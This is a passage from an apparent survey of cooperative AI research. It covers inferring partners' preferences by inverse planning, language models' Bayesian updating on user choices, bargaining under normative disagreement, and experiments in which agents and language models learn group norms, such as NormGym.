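A test can also build in an assumption about how common each convention is. Sriraman and colleagues designed a matrix game with four equally good conventions, which covered one, one, two and six actions. Self-play mostly found the largest convention because players are most likely to find it by chance. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised the agent's score by up to 40%, but the test partners were also spread evenly over the four conventions. If real strangers had also learned by trial and error, most of them would follow the largest convention, and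 training with the original self-play population would have prepared the agent better.

The most convincing tests use partners made without the training method. Sriraman and colleagues created their main set of followers with the same procedure they used for training, which gives ConventionPlay an advantage, so they also wrote some followers by hand. In the matrix game, for example, a handwritten follower repeats one action until the agent plays a particular other action, then plays that action for the rest of the game. ConventionPlay still outperformed the other methods with these followers when conventions differed in value, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on having trained with the same kind of follower.

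## Experiments on inferring a partner's preferences

An agent that has seen a cook fetch tomatoes three times can predict that the cook will fetch them again, without knowing why. If the kitchen changes, or if the agent has to choose a dish for the cook, it helps to know what the cook wants. *Inverse planning* estimates this by finding the reward functions that would best explain the cook's actions. (Hidden-utility self-play goes the other way and produces a partner from a reward function.)

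### How inverse planning works

Inverse planning assumes that a partner chooses better options more often, but not always:

P(*a* | *s*, R) ∝ exp(β U(*s*, *a*)).

Here U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of action *a* in situation *s* if the partner's reward function is R, including any later rewards that the action makes likely. β measures how reliably the partner picks the best option. At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost never makes a mistake. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to reward functions as it would to a list of types.

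Suppose β = 2 and a cook is equally likely to prefer tomatoes or onions. The preferred ingredient is worth 1 and the other 0. A cook who prefers tomatoes picks them with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and a cook who prefers onions picks tomatoes with probability 0.12. If the cook picks tomatoes three times in a row, the probability that they prefer tomatoes rises from 50% to 99.8%.

Now suppose the onions are in a storeroom and having to fetch them subtracts 1 from their value. A cook who prefers onions now values them at 1 − 1 = 0, the same as tomatoes, and so picks tomatoes half the time.

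| Kitchen | Picks tomatoes if tomatoes preferred | Picks tomatoes if onions preferred | Belief in tomatoes after three tomato choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both within reach | 0.88 | 0.12 | 99.8% |
| Onions cost 1 to reach | 0.98 | 0.50 | 88% |

An agent that overlooked the storeroom would be 99.8% confident when the evidence supports only 88%. A single onion choice in this kitchen would be stronger evidence than three tomato choices, because the probability that the cook prefers onions would then be 97%.

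If the agent doesn't know how much effort it takes to reach each ingredient, more observations of the same situation may not help. A cook who prefers onions but needs 2 units of effort to reach them picks tomatoes 88% of the time, just like a cook who prefers tomatoes and has both within reach. To tell them apart, the agent has to see the cook in a different situation, for example after putting both ingredients on the same counter.

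β raises a similar problem because only its product with the utilities affects the choice probabilities. A careful cook with a weak preference can therefore behave just like a careless cook with a strong one.

### Acting on an inferred reward

*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that sees rewards during training but afterwards only its partner's actions. The two move around a 25-cell grid containing two kinds of fruit. The partner values each kind somewhere between −1 and 1, and the agent has to help it collect the fruit it likes without getting in its way.

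The agent has two versions. AdaptPool stores a best response for each of many possible partner preferences and uses the response for the preference closest to its current estimate. AdaptDQN is a single network that takes the estimate as an extra input. Both estimate the preference by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which here means adjusting a reward function until it predicts the partner's observed actions.

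Ghosh and colleagues tested the agents with 441 different preferences. The best fixed strategies kept away from both fruits, which avoided collisions but did not help the partner. Both adaptive versions did much better with the partners that were hardest for them.

They also proved a limit on how much a wrong estimate can cost. If the estimate is off by ε, the agent loses at most

*r* [ε*c* / (1 − γ) + I √(2*b*ε) / (1 − γ)²],

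where *r* is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The numbers *c* and *b* measure how quickly the rewards and the partner's behaviour change with its preference, and I measures how much the partner's moves affect what happens next. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the second term is larger than everything the agent could earn unless I √(2*b*ε) is below 0.01. The bound therefore shows which errors matter but says little about their actual cost.

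Some estimates stayed far from the truth because different preferences produced the same behaviour. For example, a partner that dislikes both fruits avoids them however strong its dislike is. The agents still beat the fixed strategies in these cases, since they mainly needed to predict the partner's movements.

The agents updated their estimate once per 500-step game and played 1,000 games with each partner, so they were not adapting from a few observations.

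Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, tried to make the inference fast enough for more complex games. Ordinary inverse planning has to work out how a partner would act under every candidate reward function. Their method, STUN, does most of this work beforehand:

1. It trains simulated partners with randomly chosen reward functions and records how they play.
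2. It trains the agent with these partners and gives it each partner's reward function as an extra input.
3. When the agent meets a stranger, the program compares the stranger's actions with the recordings. A reward function becomes more probable if partners with similar rewards acted similarly in similar situations.
4. The program gives the agent an average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's network needs no further training.

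Averaging over the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, can lead to a better choice than using only the most probable one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a diner values tomato soup at 1 and a 40% chance that the diner is allergic and values it at −5, while onion soup is worth 0 in both cases. Tomato soup is the better choice under the most probable reward function, but its average value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so onion soup is better on average.

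Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent guided by these estimates eventually learns to play optimally. The proof assumes unlimited recordings and unlimited observations of the stranger, so it does not guarantee optimal play after a few actions.

In a game where the agents evade predators, the partners changed their goals every 20 epochs, and STUN recovered within 5 to 10 epochs. These numbers are in epochs, not games or actions, so they aren't comparable with the *k* of other experiments.

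Another experiment used a modified version of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. The partners' goals ranged from keeping their own side alive to doing as much damage as possible. On one map, STUN averaged 2.31 points with 11 partners, compared with 2.07 for the best fixed style of play and 1.80 for the best agent trained on varied goals without inferring them. STUN scored highest with nine of the 11 partners. This is good evidence that inferring a partner's goals helps when those goals lie within a range the designers have anticipated.

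### Do language models update on a user's choices?

A language model assistant also has to infer what its user wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a flight-booking task adapted from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights and recommends one, and a simulated user then reveals which flight it prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users.

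After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. They compared the model with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and with people who took the assistant's role for 48 of the users. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
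| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds didn't meaningfully improve their performance. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

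Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example conversations. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user will choose. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommends the flight the exact Bayesian program would pick, even when that flight is wrong.

| Model | Untrained, after five rounds | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
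| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learn better from the Bayesian program's guesses, even mistaken ones, than from the oracle's correct answers. The program bases its guesses only on information the model can also see. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates what the user wants, so a model can't learn how the oracle arrived at its answer.

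The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma had no practice on hotels, but its accuracy at recommending them rose from 37% untrained to 53% with oracle teaching and 66% with Bayesian teaching. For products in a simulated web shop, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. The Bayesian-taught model also learned more from informative choices, such as a choice between two flights that differ in only one feature.

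When tested on the choices of 500 real people, the untrained models started well but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to common preferences, such as for cheaper flights, which a model can guess without learning anything about the individual. The trained models did improve, and those trained by Bayesian teaching did better than the exact Bayesian program. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and the program may have ruled out preferences too readily after one inconsistent choice.

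### Knowing a preference and using it

A model could recommend the wrong flight because it inferred the user's preferences incorrectly or because it used a correct inference poorly. To separate these causes, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' trained Gemma models. The model trained with Bayesian teaching matched the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained with oracle teaching matched it 69% of the time.

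They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the networks' internal activity. The probes recovered them from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the Bayesian-taught model. When they entered these beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the Bayesian program rose by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-taught model and 9 for the oracle-taught model. The oracle-taught model therefore had useful information about its users that it didn't use.

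To test whether a belief found inside a network affects the output, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time, with both cases weighted equally. The oracle-taught model did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

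In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in seven untrained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw up to 50 film ratings by a user from one of four types. The titles were hidden so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the films. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the user would rate another film. In a simpler task with a biased coin, the larger models often became overconfident.

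The flight experiments used models now several generations old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help models trained to reason in words. *BASIS* (2026) includes newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Its turn-by-turn analysis of another model, MiniMax-M2.1, found that the first few turns may not contain enough evidence of the user's preferences and that inference becomes steadier in longer conversations.

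*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's type of strategy, follow Bayes' rule fairly well in early rounds but less well as a game goes on. A model could still become more accurate over a long interaction if the extra evidence outweighs the poorer updating.

Models also have trouble when preferences change. All 25 models tested in *HorizonBench* (2026) did slightly worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they got a question wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong answers. Ten of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so outdated preferences were far from their only difficulty.

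### When the partner wants something else

An assistant that recommends the wrong flight has usually misunderstood its user, but two agents with different interests can fail to cooperate even when they understand each other perfectly. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) study this failure in *bargaining problems*, where several agreements would benefit both players but each player prefers a different one.

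Suppose two cooks each choose a soup, and both score 0 if they choose different ones. Tomato soup is worth 4 to cook A and 1 to cook B, and onion soup is worth 2 to each. They could also toss a coin.

| Agreement | Cook A | Cook B | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Onion soup | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

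Each of the last three columns represents a *welfare function*, a rule for ranking outcomes by both players' payoffs. The utilitarian function uses the sum of the payoffs, the egalitarian function uses the smaller payoff, and the Nash function uses the product. All three are impartial, since swapping the players' names wouldn't change the ranking, but each ranks a different agreement highest. If A's developer trained it to maximise the sum and B's developer trained it to maximise the smaller payoff, the two players make different soups and both score 0. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

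Impartiality rules out some demands. If one agreement gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no reasonable impartial principle favours the second. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap positions without changing anything, a fair coin toss satisfies all the usual principles. Asymmetric games, like the one with the two soups, are the difficult cases.

### Why standard cooperative learners fail

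Stastny and colleagues tested two methods that are good at establishing cooperation. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each player in training takes into account how changes in its strategy will affect what the other learns next. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises a welfare function chosen by the developer, and a punishing strategy that it switches to when its partner appears to defect.

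Agents trained with either method typically cooperated with separately trained partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. The researchers then used a repeated game like the one with the two soups, and a coin game in which the agreement with the highest total payoff favours one player. They judged each result by whichever welfare function rated it highest, to avoid favouring one principle. Scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same principle, and steeply when they followed different ones.

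The tit-for-tat agents failed in two ways. In the repeated matrix game, they didn't count the disagreement as defection and had no other way to respond to it, so it continued. In the coin game, they punished some of the partner's attempts to be fair because they mistook them for defection.

### Norm-adaptive strategies

A *norm-adaptive* strategy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Stastny and colleagues use the word "norm" for a principle of cooperation combined with rules for detecting and punishing deviations, so two strangers can each have their own. Their version of tit-for-tat has a list of acceptable welfare functions and works as follows:

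1. The agent picks one function from the list and cooperates according to it.
2. If the partner's actions fit a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list.
3. If it detects defection instead, it punishes the partner as before.

This resembles inference over types, with principles as the types. Because the agent draws at random, two flexible agents won't swap sides forever, as the drivers do when each copies the other's last move. If both cooks accept both the sum and the smaller payoff as principles, draw each with equal probability, and notice a mismatch after one round, they will disagree for one round on average.

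In the repeated matrix game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. In both bargaining games, results improved considerably even when only one agent was flexible.

### Exploiting a flexible partner

A partner can exploit this flexibility. If B accepts only onion soup and A accepts either, A will always get onion soup and score 2 instead of 4. Stastny and colleagues raise this objection but reply that flexibility is still better than a breakdown. If B won't compromise, A would score 0 by refusing onion soup, so developers have a reason to include principles besides their favourite.

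This reply is less convincing if the partner is flexible too. Suppose each cook picks its favourite principle with some probability and the other principle otherwise, and both pick again after every mismatch.

| A draws its favourite | B draws its favourite | Failed rounds on average | Chance of agreeing on A's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 50% |

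A gains by being stubborn if B isn't, but if both are stubborn, they waste more rounds and neither gets its way more often. ConventionPlay's approach of probing first and then giving way is harder to use here, because B benefits if A believes B will never give way.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no strategy can avoid this trade-off completely. If two players insist on different principles, each of which leads to an equilibrium, neither can score more than it would have by accepting the other's principle. Otherwise, accepting would not be a best response, and the other's principle would not lead to an equilibrium. (Their published bound also states that neither player can score more than under its own principle, which does not follow from this argument.) A strategy that does better than this with many different partners can't be part of an equilibrium, so some partner could exploit it.

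Punishment can make the outcome much worse. In some repeated games, two players who each follow a reasonable principle can provably end up punishing each other forever. Once this starts, each gets no more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff.

Their tit-for-tat agents also need to know each other's rewards, which a real agent would have to infer. Inverse planning assumes that a partner's actions reflect its true preferences, but a bargaining partner may have a reason to exaggerate. If B acts as if onion soup were worth 4 to it instead of 2, the apparent sum for onion soup rises to 6. An agent that maximises the sum will then choose onion soup over tomato soup, and B will get 2 instead of 1.

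## Experiments on learning a group's norms

A norm applies to a whole group, unlike one agent's preference, so a newcomer can learn it by watching any member. The newcomer can also learn from sanctions, which it doesn't have as evidence when it infers a preference.

### What a newcomer can observe

A newcomer has three kinds of evidence: acts by other members that nobody objects to, sanctions on other members, and sanctions on itself. Suppose a room has a left, a bottom and a right door. The newcomer knows that the group follows one of six rules. Either everyone must leave by one particular door, or nobody may leave by one particular door. If members sanction every violation and nothing else, three observations settle the matter:

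| Observation | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | all six |
| a member leaves by the left door and nobody objects | only left, never bottom, never right |
| a member leaves by the bottom door and the others object | only left, never bottom |
| the newcomer leaves by the right door and nobody objects | never bottom |

If the rule is the same for everyone, the newcomer learns no more from being sanctioned than from seeing somebody else sanctioned for the same act. Acting itself lets the newcomer choose which act to test, but it is penalized if it guesses wrong. In this example it didn't need to test the right-hand door, because both remaining rules allowed it to leave by the left-hand one.

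Without visible sanctions, a newcomer has weaker evidence of a norm. Members who always use the left door may be following a rule or just using the nearest door. The newcomer can learn more from their behaviour when following a rule would mean giving something up, for example when they walk past a nearer door to use the left one.

### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested how much a newcomer can learn from behaviour alone. They combined several games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples regrow faster when other apples surround them and more slowly when the river is polluted, so somebody has to clean it. Each agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer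 or an "egalitarian".

The learner considers 68 possible rules, 31 of them prohibitions and 37 obligations. A prohibition bars an action that would have a particular effect, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

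Each rule starts with a probability of 5%, and the learner follows it once the probability reaches 95%. The learner updates its beliefs by inverse planning, with rules in place of reward functions. For each rule, it calculates the long-run value of an agent's actions as if that rule were the only one in force. The agent gets a reward of −1 for breaking a prohibition and +1 for fulfilling an obligation. The learner then predicts the agent's choice from these values, with β = 1, and updates the probability of each rule separately.

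Suppose an agent stands next to an apple in someone else's territory and can take it or walk on. Without a rule against taking it, taking the apple is worth 1 more than walking on, so the agent takes it with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73. With the rule, the penalty cancels the gain and the probability falls to 0.5. Each time the agent leaves the apple, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 0.5/0.27, or about 1.9. The learner has to see about ten apples left alone in a row to raise its probability that the rule exists from 5% to 95%.

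In the main experiment, a learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents who followed five norms. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real norms. These averages imply that it accepted about 13 rules, about nine of them wrong. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, the learner again accepted about nine wrong rules.

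Some of the learner's mistakes came from judging each rule separately. A cleaner who starts work when the river is 30% polluted also obeys a rule to clean it at 40%, so the learner accepts both rules. In a full calculation, one rule could explain the behaviour and make the other unnecessary, but the calculation would have to compare 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) possible sets of rules. The learner also mistook regularities of the environment for norms. Because the agents kept the river fairly clean, the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when pollution exceeded 55%.

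The learner made the opposite mistake with a norm that was hard to follow, underestimating how likely it was to be real. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's belief in this norm averaged only 40%. A sanction on the farmer would have helped by showing that the others expected the payment.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then had agents die and newcomers replace them. A prohibition on taking apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway because every ten steps they redrew the set of norms they followed.

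In another experiment, three learners started with no norms and no experienced agents to learn from. Each tried out possible rules and took the others' behaviour as evidence. They came to agree on rules, many of them pointless, such as not moving when facing east. The learners relied on the wrong assumption that the others already knew the norms, so they treated each other's guesses as established practice.

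None of these experiments included sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built the agents to want to comply with any norm they believed existed, so the results concern only how agents learn the norms. The researchers suggest that sanctions would add both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

### Conventions learned as habits

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that *model-free* learners need. A model-free learner gradually comes to prefer actions that have led to reward, much as people form habits, rather than planning ahead with a model of the game. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) tested whether a group of 24 such learners could establish a convention.

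The agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and it can change the colour of unripe plants. The more plants share a colour, the faster their berries ripen. All the agents therefore gain if most plants are one colour, but they disagree about which colour it should be.

In a long training run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 were split between three colours. At first, each group planted its own colour, but the blue and yellow groups later also started planting red. Even when all 24 agents liked the same colour, they stopped planting once it covered about 58% of the field, because each preferred to eat and leave the planting to others.

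Köster and colleagues then tested whether agents could switch conventions from one game to the next. They trained 12 networks and drew each game's 24 players from them at random, so the mix of tastes varied. The agents didn't learn to work out which colour had the most support in the current game and plant it, even though each game lasted 8,000 steps and their networks could remember earlier steps. However, they had limited incentive to learn this, because five of the 12 networks preferred red, so red had the most supporters in most games.

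Agents could also zap each other, which removed the target from the game for 200 steps. Conventions became stronger when the researchers disabled zapping. The zaps weren't linked to any norm, so a newcomer couldn't have learned one from them.

The gap between 300 steps and millions is partly due to what the learners knew beforehand. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner started with a model of the game to plan with and a list of candidate rules that included the true ones. The agents in the berry field had to learn everything from experience, including how to move and eat.

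### NormGym

A language model does not need a list of candidate rules or a new training run for each group. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can work out a hidden norm by taking part in a simulated community. The model joins as a newcomer and moves around a grid that represents a café or another public place, with five to nine other agents. It must reach two goals in order, such as the counter and then a door. Each agent wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group.

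Breaking the norm is always physically possible. When an agent does so, a red X appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal. To prevent models from relying on norms they already know, the researchers wrote 50 arbitrary ones in four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door. |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row. |
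| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps to the left of the counter, then straight back. |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange leaves by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right. |

Each norm goes through two phases:

1. **Learning.** The model spends 200 steps in the café. At every step, it chooses an action and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are usually violations to observe. The model's memory covers the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with sanctions.
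2. **Testing.** The model keeps its final belief and can no longer revise it. It plays three games in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a different place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm.

A test counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals within 100 steps with no violations. The percentages below are for the café, except those in the last column.

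| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

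Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures happened because it hadn't learned the norm, rather than because it couldn't follow it. The models applied what they did learn fairly well in new places. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Each model learned each norm only once, so one unlucky learning phase could make it fail all three café tests. If the three tests always had the same result, the standard error of Opus 5's score would be about 7 percentage points.

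Li and colleagues had 50 people try two norms each from a set of 25, an average of four attempts per norm. The human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, not the average, so it doesn't show that people generally do better than Opus 5. If each attempt had an even chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. The researchers used the figure to check that people can solve the tasks.

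Two versions of a conventional reinforcement learning agent, trained separately for each norm for a million steps, achieved joint success rates of 8.0% and 12.7%. Without penalties, one version completed every task in the café. With penalties, it spent more than half its steps waiting and completed few tasks. This waiting resembles the way Bob may learn to opt out in Ni and colleagues' communication game.

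### Learning mainly from their own mistakes

To track what the models had learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the belief a model wrote at each step with the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its verdicts. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

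Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' compliant behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that moving within a distance of six of a member of another group was forbidden. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. NormGym sanctions every violation, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the rule. The model dropped this belief only after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

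Limited memory doesn't explain this. The agents made about three such moves per step, so the last ten steps alone contained around 30 counterexamples.

The difference between a model's own penalties and those of others may partly depend on how the model received the information. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe a written list of every agent's sanctions. In the appendix, sanctions on others appear only as red marks in an image, while the prompt also states the newcomer's own sanctions. If the appendix is accurate, the models may have overlooked some of the marks. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on watching others and on their own violations.

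Like the Bayesian learner, the models inferred rules that didn't exist. Of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were unsupported additions and 29% only restated the task. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added rules about the route to the exit and areas to avoid. An unnecessary rule lowers the joint success score only if it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals or leads it to break the real norm.

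### Training on norms

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained separate versions for each family, so every test norm resembled norms from training. They also compared four training tasks:

| Training task | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Joint success in NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.0% |
| pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
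| choose a permitted action that leads to the goal | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved a lot on the tasks it practised, but little of this carried over to learning a new norm through interaction. With 17 norms and three tests for each, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51, too few to establish that combining the two tasks is the best approach. After training, the model's beliefs still hardly changed when it saw other agents' behaviour or sanctions.

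The evidence in these experiments is unusually clear because the other agents follow scripts, the norm never changes, and everyone can see each sanction immediately. Real groups often let violations pass. If members sanctioned only half of them, a newcomer who started with even odds would need to see five unsanctioned acts, instead of one, to be 95% sure that no rule forbade the act. The training results come from a single small model and may not hold for larger ones.

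### Norms in a debate

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives a newcomer much vaguer feedback than a red X on the move that broke the norm. The paper shares two authors with NormGym. The newcomer, a small language model (Gemma-3 4B), joins two GPT-5-nano agents in answering difficult exam questions. After a first attempt, agents share their answers and reasoning, then revise. But the two members share theirs with the newcomer only if its message follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response."

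The 48 norms are rules about the form of the message, such as including a smiley, writing fewer than 50 words, or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". In each round, a preset probability determines whether the newcomer only watches the members or takes part, so it doesn't choose when to test a guess. The newcomer has an incentive to learn the norm because it answers more questions correctly when it can see the members' reasoning.

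A newcomer with a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norms, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate module that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They compared four versions:

- **Direct edit** rewrites the message to resemble those of the members.
- **Infer and edit** first describes the norm in words, then applies the description.
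- **Contrastive** compares members' messages with the newcomer's messages that they refused to answer.
- **Theory of mind** estimates what each member believes the norm to be and revises its own guess after each debate.

All four depended heavily on which language model the module used. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for the two smaller models. Direct edit did best overall, at 61%. Infer and edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model, probably because a wrong description spoils every message that follows. With the modules, the newcomer also learns that norms exist and matter, which may account for some of their advantage over plain memory.

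Some scores are low because the norm is hard to follow, even for a model that has identified it. Messages included a required check mark 79% of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice, as another norm required, only 6% of the time.

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer could in principle tell these habits from the norm, since members who lacked one still took part in the debate. But the modules that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the module's description also listed as required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. The modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied them often.

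In a final experiment, the newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and members had habits that took many words to copy, such as opening with a sonnet. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier research in which young children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback. The models kept copying, and often had too few words left to give the answer or follow the norm. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

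GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test in NormGym, where all the other agents shared a habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. It kept a perfect score on six of eight norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. Li and colleagues had picked only norms on which the model already had a perfect score, so the test doesn't show whether it would ignore such habits when the norm is harder to find.

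## Trials with human partners

People also have to work out strangers' conventions, and psychologists use picture-description games to measure how fast they do it. Two players see the same set of *tangrams*, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, with no established names. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. The same figures keep coming up, so the players can settle on names for them. In an example from a 1964 experiment, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini".

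Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs who played online with 12 tangrams. Each figure came up once in each of six blocks. After every choice, both players saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had picked. Directors used fewer words as the game went on, and tended to drop whole clauses at a time once the matcher had understood. In the first block, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, often a question, compared with 4% in the last block.

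*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reports that a pair can shorten its description of a figure to one or two words within three to six uses of the figure. With 12 figures, that is 36 to 72 rounds in total.

### Why descriptions get shorter

Hawkins and colleagues explain the shortening with a model of a speaker who wants to be understood but also wants to save words. The value of describing object *o* with the words *u* is

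U(*u*; *o*) = (1 − *w*) log L(*o* | *u*) − *w* *c*(*u*),

where L(*o* | *u*) is the probability that the listener picks *o* after hearing *u*, *c*(*u*) is the length of the description, and *w* is the weight of the cost. The speaker doesn't know exactly what the words mean to this listener, and so averages over the possibilities.

Suppose a speaker has two words that might describe the right one of two figures. The speaker thinks each word has a 55% chance of meaning the right figure to the listener, so a single word misleads the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses both words, the listener takes both correctly 30% of the time and both wrongly 20% of the time. The rest of the time, the words seem to contradict each other and the listener guesses.

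The listener picks the right figure 55% of the time whether the speaker uses one word or two. But with two words the listener is less often confident in the wrong answer, and the logarithm penalises such confidence heavily. After a few successes, the speaker is fairly sure that the listener understands both words. The second word then adds little except length, so the speaker drops it.

### What carries over to the next partner

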